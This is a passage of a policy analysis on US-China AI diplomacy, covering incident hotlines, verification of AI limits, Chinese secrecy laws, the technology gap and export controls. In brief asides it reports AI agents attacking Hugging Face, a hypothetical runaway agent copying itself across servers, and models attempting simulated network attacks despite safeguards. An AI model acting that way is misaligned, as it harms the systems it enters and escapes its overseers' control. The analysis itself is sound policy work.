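A trade war began the same year, so Beijing may have decided it had little left to gain from restraint. Burke offers two other explanations. Xi may have seen the deal as a personal promise to Obama that expired when Trump took office. Or Chinese officials may have thought they were complying with the deal, because technology with both civilian and military uses could count as a matter of national security.

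Nearly all advanced AI has both kinds of use, so a promise that depended on a developer's purpose would be just as easy to reinterpret. The word "knowingly" also left a loophole in the 2015 deal, because officials could claim not to know what China's many contractors and semi-private hackers were doing. But the case shows that Xi can make his security services change direction within weeks when he wants something and has a deadline.

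### Taiwan and the 2024 suspension

Beijing is also willing to suspend talks over unrelated disputes. On 17 July 2024 the Foreign Ministry announced that China had suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation. The two governments had held one round in Washington the previous November. Spokesperson Lin Jian blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and said Washington would have to respect China's core interests for the talks to continue.

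Suspending the talks let China show its anger over Taiwan while losing little that it valued. American officials had wanted the talks more than Chinese officials did, and had hoped to learn about a nuclear force that Beijing prefers to keep secret.

Yet four months later, with the arms sales unresolved, Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. So Beijing does not always link security questions to Taiwan. It had suspended a series of meetings, which it could easily resume, and Xi then agreed to a single sentence that he had his own reasons to support. The AI dialogue is also a series of meetings, so if Washington approved a large arms package for Taiwan, China could cancel the next round the same day.

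### The calls that nobody answered

The two countries have had a presidential hotline since 1998, a line between defence ministries since 2008, one for space since 2015 and one for cybercrime since 2016. Chinese officials have often declined to use these lines and other channels when tension was highest.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island with 24 people aboard. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry waited 12 hours before answering a call from the US ambassador. Two years earlier, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, Jiang Zemin had refused to take President Clinton's call for several days.

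Communication was no better during the balloon incident of early 2023. As a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, American diplomats asked Beijing about it and at first got no answer. According to *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023), China then shared information slowly, evidently assuming the balloon was a minor matter. After an American fighter shot it down, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese Defence Ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

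One reason analysts give for the silence is that Chinese officials have no authority to speak before the leadership has decided what to say. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders flow down much more easily than information flows up, and in which a junior official who talked to a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Nobody wants to answer the phone until leaders have consulted everyone concerned, which may take days. John Schaus, a former US official, told VOA after the balloon incident that the Chinese side needs time to "figure out what the story is" before it will schedule a call.

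Chinese leaders also suspect that hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks, because the US Navy may sail closer to the Chinese coast if it knows it can defuse an incident by phone. Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese leaders see the hotline as a way for Washington to escape the consequences of its provocations. The South China Morning Post's *Unanswered phones, missed signals* adds that uncertainty is useful to Beijing because it may discourage American patrols.

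Delay can also be useful for bargaining. According to a RAND analysis quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building. What now?*, hotlines let senior Chinese bodies "signal resolve, assign blame, and stall" until they have the most leverage. Chen notes that PLA writings recommend turning an unavoidable crisis to political advantage.

However, Chinese officers have answered when they were afraid. In the autumn of 2020, Beijing worried that Trump might start a conflict before the election, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, used the defence line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. The two men talked again for over an hour in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In both cases China wanted to know what the United States was about to do, whereas in 2001 and 2023 the Americans wanted answers from China.

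### A warning about a runaway agent

The usefulness of the new AI incident channel will depend partly on which country's system has caused the trouble.

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know whether it was under attack, as in 2020, and Chinese officials would probably take the call. If a Chinese agent got loose in American networks, Beijing would have to call first and admit a failure. The closest precedent is the balloon, which China said was a civilian machine that had strayed by accident. Beijing was slow to explain it even when asked. The hardest case would be an agent whose owner nobody could identify, because each government might wait for the other to admit responsibility.

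China's suspicion that crisis channels encourage recklessness is weaker for AI than at sea. An AI incident channel does not legitimise American patrols near China, although a Chinese official might argue that it makes careless American laboratories more acceptable. Chinese officials' lack of authority to speak is just as much a problem for AI, and it does more harm because software can spread quickly. A 12-hour delay after the 2001 collision did not worsen the damage to either aircraft, but an AI agent that copies itself from server to server could reach many more systems in that time.

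Under Chinese measures in force since November 2025, most network operators must report a significant cybersecurity incident to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour. The measures partly create the domestic reporting duty that Triolo described to VOA. But officials wrote them to address harm to networks and data, and it is unclear whether a developer would have to report an AI agent that damaged only foreign systems. The measures also set no deadline for telling another country about an incident.

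Even governments that act promptly could be late, because a developer may take days to learn that its own AI agents caused an incident. OpenAI dates its agents' attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026, but it did not work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July.

Some of the remaining delay could be removed in advance. Freeman and McFarland relay the risk researcher Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text-only hotline. Chinese officials could consult one another before replying, and a duty officer could confirm receipt without committing to anything. Messages about AI could be limited to basic facts, as Qi suggested for a military channel. Xi would then have to authorise a named office to send them without asking him each time. That standing permission would matter more than the equipment, but it would go against officials' habit of waiting for his instructions.

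### What verification would require

A country damaged by an incident can partly verify the other side's notice by comparing it with its own logs. A limit on AI development would apply to work done entirely inside the other country, so each side would need other evidence of compliance.

Verification of AI limits would usually start with computing power because chips can be counted. Suppose the two governments capped any single training run at 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to reach the cap, and 30,000 such chips working together would need about 96 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips at a site could work out how long it would need to reach the cap, and visit more often than that. Thirty thousand chips and their cooling would also draw tens of megawatts, so the site would be hard to hide from satellites and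 grid records.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could check what AI chips had been used for. Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model it was training. The developer would keep a full account of each training run, including the data and the code. Inspectors would take records from a sample of chips, then use the developer's account to repeat short stretches of the training and see whether the results matched. Governments would also track the chips from the factory, to keep developers from training on undeclared ones.

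| Check | What it would show | How a government or company could evade it | What China would have to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most training the country could do in a given time | Smuggled chips, secret production, chips rented abroad | Factory and purchase records |
| Access to data centres, or sensors inside them | Whether declared chips are there and how hard they are working | A hidden or military site | Buildings, power use and some network equipment |
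| Training records | The size of a run and how the developer carried it out | False logs, or a large run disguised as several small ones | Code, data and parts of the model |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | Keeping the best model back | The model itself, unless anyone can already download it |

Counting chips is already difficult. McGuire lists smuggling through third countries and remote access to foreign data centres among the ways Chinese companies get American computing power. A company that had smuggled its chips would have reason to hide them from both Chinese and American inspectors, unless the agreement offered some form of amnesty.

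### Secrecy and data laws

Several Chinese laws would make this kind of openness illegal without official permission.

- The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence. The revision also requires officials to protect "work secrets", information that falls short of a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. Companies need a security review before they send "important data" abroad.
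- The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, extends to any documents or data that bear on national security and interests, a category broad enough to include an AI company's training records.
- Rules on software flaws, also from 2021, forbid people to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreigners other than the product's supplier. An alert that explained how a runaway agent had broken in might contain exactly that.

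These laws require companies and officials to keep quiet by default. An engineer who answered an inspector's question too fully could face an espionage investigation, and few would take that risk on the basis of a summit communiqué. But the leadership can still make an agreement, because the Party can authorise disclosure or change the laws. It made domestic rules for chemical plants before the inspectors came. A legal exemption for AI inspectors would be strong evidence that Beijing meant to comply.

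Washington would have similar objections. American developers guard their models as trade secrets, and the government would be unlikely to welcome Chinese sensors in data centres that also serve the Pentagon. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on methods for verifying arms control, until the programme collapsed amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) want US national laboratories to help again by bringing more technical experts into unofficial dialogues. They name the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia, the laboratory that published their paper.

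### Is verification impossible?

McGuire wrote before the May 2026 summit that any AI safety agreement with China "would be impossible to verify". He gave no technical argument, but he has worked on arms control with Russia. His claim also has some support, because nobody has yet built and tested a complete system for checking whether rivals are keeping to limits on AI development.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful. It finds that governments could eventually use six largely independent approaches to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work, so if one failed, others might still catch a violation. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through interviews and protection for whistleblowers. The paper adds that much of the technology does not exist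 yet or has not faced a determined attacker. The three approaches that rely on people would be hard to use in China, because a whistleblower who contacted foreign inspectors could be prosecuted as a spy.

So McGuire is right about a strict cap on development today, especially one covering the PLA. Progress in AI adds to the difficulty, because as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, breaking a cap may take only a modest data centre where it once took a giant one. Shavit's method would catch a large undeclared training run on monitored chips but not a small one on chips nobody knew about.

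The word "any" is too strong, though. If China promised that its companies would test models for dangerous biological knowledge before release, American testers could download every open-weight model and check the result without a visa or a Chinese official's permission. They could catch a company that released a dangerous model, but they could not check models that a laboratory kept for its own use. A promise to report incidents would also be partly checkable, because some unreported incidents would be discovered in the victim's networks.

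McGuire's recommendation depends on verification too. He expects that if the United States widened its lead, Beijing would comply for fear of "detection and reprisal", which superior American AI would make easier. If Washington could detect violations under those conditions, verification is a matter of degree, and the useful question is how large a violation must be to be noticed.

### Where the comparisons fail

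Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from its shock wave, and the victim of trade-secret theft can find traces on its own computers. Training an AI model produces neither kind of evidence, so China would have to supply most of the evidence that it was complying with limits on development. The test ban and the 2015 deal on cyber theft are therefore better precedents for agreements to report AI incidents than for limits on AI development.

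The chemical treaty provides that kind of access, but it only asked companies to give up something they did not want to sell. A chemical plant can make fertiliser all year without making nerve gas. In AI, the model that can find dangerous flaws in software may also be the developer's best product, so a limit would restrict what the developer sells. Chemical inspectors also know which chemicals to look for, whereas researchers still argue about how to tell that a model has become dangerous.

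Verifying the destruction of an AI model would also be difficult. Inspectors can watch workers burn a stockpile of mustard gas and know that it is gone. But a trained model is a file, so a company could delete it in front of an American inspector and keep a copy on a few drives in another city. Counting chips would not reveal the copy. An agreement would therefore have to stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it, the kind of limit Beijing has been least willing to discuss.

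## The technology gap and willingness to accept limits

A limit on AI development would hold both countries roughly where they are, with China behind. Some analysts think Beijing will refuse such limits until it loses hope of catching up, and that Washington should therefore widen its lead. Others think a wider lead would make Beijing more suspicious of limits and less likely to accept them.

### The case for a wider lead

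In May 2026, shortly before Trump went to Beijing, McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argued that the United States should widen its lead. He sees a shared interest, because a terrorist group that used an AI model to build a biological weapon could threaten both countries. But he thinks Beijing is more afraid of falling further behind the United States than of such a group.

He put the gap at eight months, which he considers significant but small enough for China to believe it can close. As long as Chinese leaders believe that, they will refuse any limit that slows their companies, because it would take away their chance of reaching parity. In the meantime, he expects them to use safety talks to seek American technology, and he sees their complaints at Geneva in 2024 about chips as an example.

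McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could relax its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which he prefers, by closing the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips or make their own with American equipment. He believes this could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, because China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms have.

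He argues that if China were that far behind, it would see American models as a grave threat to its security. Beijing would then make a concession to get even modest limits on those models, and it would keep its side of the deal for fear of being caught breaking it.

One weakness in McGuire's argument is that his deal requires the United States to accept some limit on its own models, even though he expects China to have "little leverage" in such talks. A two-year lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. But Trump has so far treated the current lead as a reason not to add guardrails, and a bigger one might not change his mind.

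### How large the gap is

McGuire's figure of eight months matches a measurement published the same month by CAISI (2026), the US government's model-testing centre. The table also includes CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), longer-term figures from the research institute Epoch AI, and calculations by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

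| Comparison | Chinese lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of each country, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), on CAISI's tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, on hacking tasks | About 4 months | CAISI |
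| Kimi K3 (July 2026), on an index weighted towards everyday tasks | About 1.5 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's broader index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Time for a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 | About 11 months (forecast) | scaling01 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90 percent of a well-known public set of science questions correctly, compared with 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and questions from those tests may end up in its training data.

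The gap also varies by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind those models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

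Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. The 11-month figure is instead an estimate of how long Chinese developers will need to match a particular American model. That wait can be longer than the backward-looking gap, especially if American progress speeds up.

Other comparisons measure the gap in scores rather than in time. Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity, citing Stanford University's AI Index, which put the two countries' best models 2.7 percent apart in March 2026. The figure compares their scores on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Closing a small gap in scores can still take months. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their strongest.

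Eight months was therefore a fair estimate of the gap in May. By July, broad tests suggested four to six months, with a larger gap on the hardest hacking tasks. Companies in both countries have released more models since then, so the gap may have changed again.

Nobody appears to have independently checked McGuire's 2 percent figure or his forecast of an 18-to-24-month lead. The 2 percent compares Chinese chip production with the computing power of American firms. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) instead measures domestic chips' share of AI accelerator shipments within China, which it puts at more than 41 percent in 2025. The two figures can both be right if Chinese companies buy far less computing power than American ones.

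Foreign chips matter a great deal to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

That allows a rough check on McGuire's forecast. Suppose China's total computing power would otherwise double every year. Losing all of this computing power, about 40 percent of the total, would put China about nine months behind its expected path. If its models were delayed by the same amount, an eight-month gap would become 17 months, just short of McGuire's lower figure. If computing power doubled every six months, the delay would be only four or five months. Washington is also unlikely to close every route, so his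 forecast looks possible but optimistic.

### The case that pressure backfires

Critics of export controls can point to what Beijing did when Washington relaxed them. In July 2025 the United States cleared the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, for sale to China. Beijing then opened a security investigation that effectively banned the chip, and later kept out the more powerful H200, according to *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026). In April 2026 DeepSeek said it was switching to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had just called that prospect "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

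The terms of sale help explain the refusal. According to a Fudan University analysis, American rules of January 2026 required Nvidia to pay Washington a share of the revenue and send the chips through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. By the May summit Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The Fudan analysis concludes that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical computing systems on suppliers it cannot rely on.

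On this view, export controls gradually weaken the leverage they are supposed to create. Every restriction sends more customers to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which gives them money and experience. McGuire's 2 percent figure implies they are still very far behind. But if they make enough good chips, Washington will no longer gain leverage by offering access to American chips or threatening to cut it off.

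Controls may also change how Beijing sees a limit on development. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, who argues that Washington wants AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. A July commentary in the *Global Times* claimed that Washington no longer expects to knock China out and wants to keep its advantage for as long as possible. Anyone who believes this would see a freeze as giving Washington what it wants. The CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian raised a similar suspicion about safety talks before September.

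Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a milder version of the argument in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). She writes that treating China only as a rival may win support in Washington but leaves less room for work on shared dangers. It may also make it harder for an official in Beijing to propose slowing down, because colleagues could accuse him of helping the Americans.

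Chinese commentators have an interest in claiming that export controls don't work, and Beijing's strong protests suggest that they do have an effect. No one has shown that Beijing would accept limits on AI if the controls were lifted. Its refusal of the H20 and H200 chips suggests that relaxing controls may now gain the United States less than it once did. Xi also accepted human control over nuclear launch in 2024, even though the export controls were still in force.

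### Reactions to the November chip rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule aimed at foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent chips they cannot import. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). By a rough calculation, the threshold equals 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

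Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions typical economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also accused Washington of overstretching national security, the complaint Xi had made in July. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but asked in the same statement for a return to consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* said the rule would not stop China's progress in AI. One expert, Chen Hong of East China Normal University, blamed political pressure and power struggles in Washington.

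Beijing may also draw conclusions from who wrote the rule. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with helping to write it (BIS 2026). The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI talks, so a Chinese official who suspects that safety talks serve containment can now point to its role in the rule.

Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers, as the two sides of the debate predict. The Business Times reported that shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent the next day, while shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent.

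Beijing did not cancel the summit. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, it promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times. In the same report, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" and said China needed to stop the spiral of new export controls. Beijing also had a trade truce to protect. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals.

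These events do not settle the argument. The rule did not drive Beijing away from AI talks, at least not immediately, which counts against the strongest claims about backlash. But Beijing also did not offer to limit development, and three days was too little time for the rule to widen the technology gap.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how both arguments could be right under different conditions. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates for China.

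Suppose a trailing state values parity with its rival at 100, its current second place at 60, and falling far behind at 20. It can accept a freeze, under which neither state builds more capable models, or keep racing.

If it races, it has a 50 percent chance of reaching parity (worth 100) and a 50 percent chance of falling far behind (worth 20). Racing also carries a 10 percent chance of a serious AI accident, which would reduce its payoff by 50. The expected payoff of racing is therefore 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 55.

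If a state in second place accepts the freeze, it keeps that position (worth 60) unless its rival cheats, in which case it falls far behind (worth 20). With a 20 percent chance of cheating, the freeze is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, slightly less than racing, so the state narrowly prefers to race.

| Case | Chance of catching up | Value of second place | Harm from an accident | Chance the rival cheats | Racing | Freeze | Choice |
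|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 60 | 50 | 20% | 55 | 52 | Race |
| A worse accident | 50% | 60 | 100 | 20% | 50 | 52 | Freeze |
| Better verification | 50% | 60 | 50 | 5% | 55 | 58 | Freeze |
| A wider gap lowers the chance of catching up | 30% | 60 | 50 | 20% | 39 | 52 | Freeze |
| A wider gap also makes second place worth less | 30% | 30 | 50 | 20% | 39 | 28 | Race |

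The last two rows show the disagreement over the gap. McGuire expects a wider U.S. lead to make a freeze more attractive to China by reducing its hope of winning the race. His critics expect a wider lead to also make second place much worse, because a freeze would lock in a larger disadvantage. With a 30 percent chance of catching up, this state accepts the freeze only if it values second place at more than about 44.

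McGuire could reply that a wide gap also makes losing the race more dangerous. If falling far behind were worth 0 instead of 20 in the last row, racing would be worth 25 and the freeze 24, so the choice would be almost even.

How high the limit is set also matters. If it were above anything either country has built, China could keep improving its models until it reached the same level as the United States. If the state in the example valued that outcome at 90, the agreement would be worth 76, compared with 55 for racing. But Washington would have more reason to object, because it would be agreeing to let its lead disappear.

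The calculation leaves out accidents during a freeze and the trailing state's chance to cheat. It also treats the state as a single person. In China, economic planners and security officials would probably value second place differently, and Xi would have to choose between their views.

### What evidence would separate the two views

The new chip rule could test McGuire's argument if Washington enforces it and the gap grows beyond a year. If he is right, Chinese officials would then start asking for limits on American models and offer something in return. His critics would expect fewer meetings, more secrecy about Chinese models and more money for domestic chips.

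If Chinese models instead catch up with American ones, Beijing would have little reason to accept limits, according to McGuire's argument. His critics would expect it to be more open to a ceiling that is the same for both countries. The PLA's 2013 strategy book, which advised building up nuclear forces before bargaining over them, also suggests that talks would come after China has caught up.

The events of 2026 slightly favour the critics. The gap seems to have narrowed between April and June on CAISI's tests, and over the year Beijing agreed to a dialogue and to notice of incidents. Its official language about loss of control became stronger. But none of these steps slowed any Chinese developer, and McGuire's claim is about limits that would slow them. The trade truce also gave Beijing a separate reason to cooperate.

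A better test would be for American officials to first propose agreed conditions for pausing the training of a model, similar to those Liu Chong of CICIR suggested, while leaving export controls unchanged. If Beijing refused, they could repeat the offer with some relief from the controls. If Beijing then accepted, that would suggest the controls had been the obstacle. A second refusal would support McGuire, though Beijing might also refuse because it feared espionage or expected Washington to cheat.

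Access to rented chips would suit this test better than chip sales. Washington cannot easily recover chips it has sold, but it could order a foreign data centre to cut off a Chinese customer if Beijing broke the agreement. The November rule restricts rented access, which would be the easiest kind to offer for a trial period.

### Threats from non-state actors

Criminals and terrorists who use AI threaten both governments, so the technology gap might not prevent cooperation against them. Fudan University quotes Bessent as saying in May that he wanted a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". McGuire agrees that the two countries share this interest, and Xiao names biological weapons and cyberattacks as areas for joint work.

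In the numerical example, a rule about who may use a finished model would barely affect China's chance of catching up. A Chinese laboratory could still train the best model it could, provided it kept dangerous abilities away from the public. Beijing would therefore have much less reason to refuse such a rule than to refuse a freeze.

Open-weight models make the absence of agreed limits more dangerous. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop attacks on software in ten test tasks, and that it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models tested. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

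Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a rule that covered only closed models would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by little. An effective rule would have to stop developers from releasing the weights of some dangerous models. That would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because several leading Chinese companies depend on open release, while the top American developers mostly keep their models closed. Beijing could again see the rule as an attempt to contain China.

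Measures against theft raise a similar difficulty. The White House has accused actors based mainly in China of large-scale "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more advanced one. Safeguards that make American companies' models harder for criminals to copy or misuse might also make distillation harder. Washington would welcome that effect, but Beijing might suspect it was the safeguards' real purpose.

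A narrower agreement on biological weapons would avoid most of these problems. Developers in both countries could remove specialist knowledge of dangerous pathogens from their training data and test each model for it before release. China's safety framework already recommends leaving out sensitive weapons material, and most customers would not notice the difference. Doing the same for hacking would be much harder, because the skills that help an attacker break into software also help a programmer find and fix its flaws.
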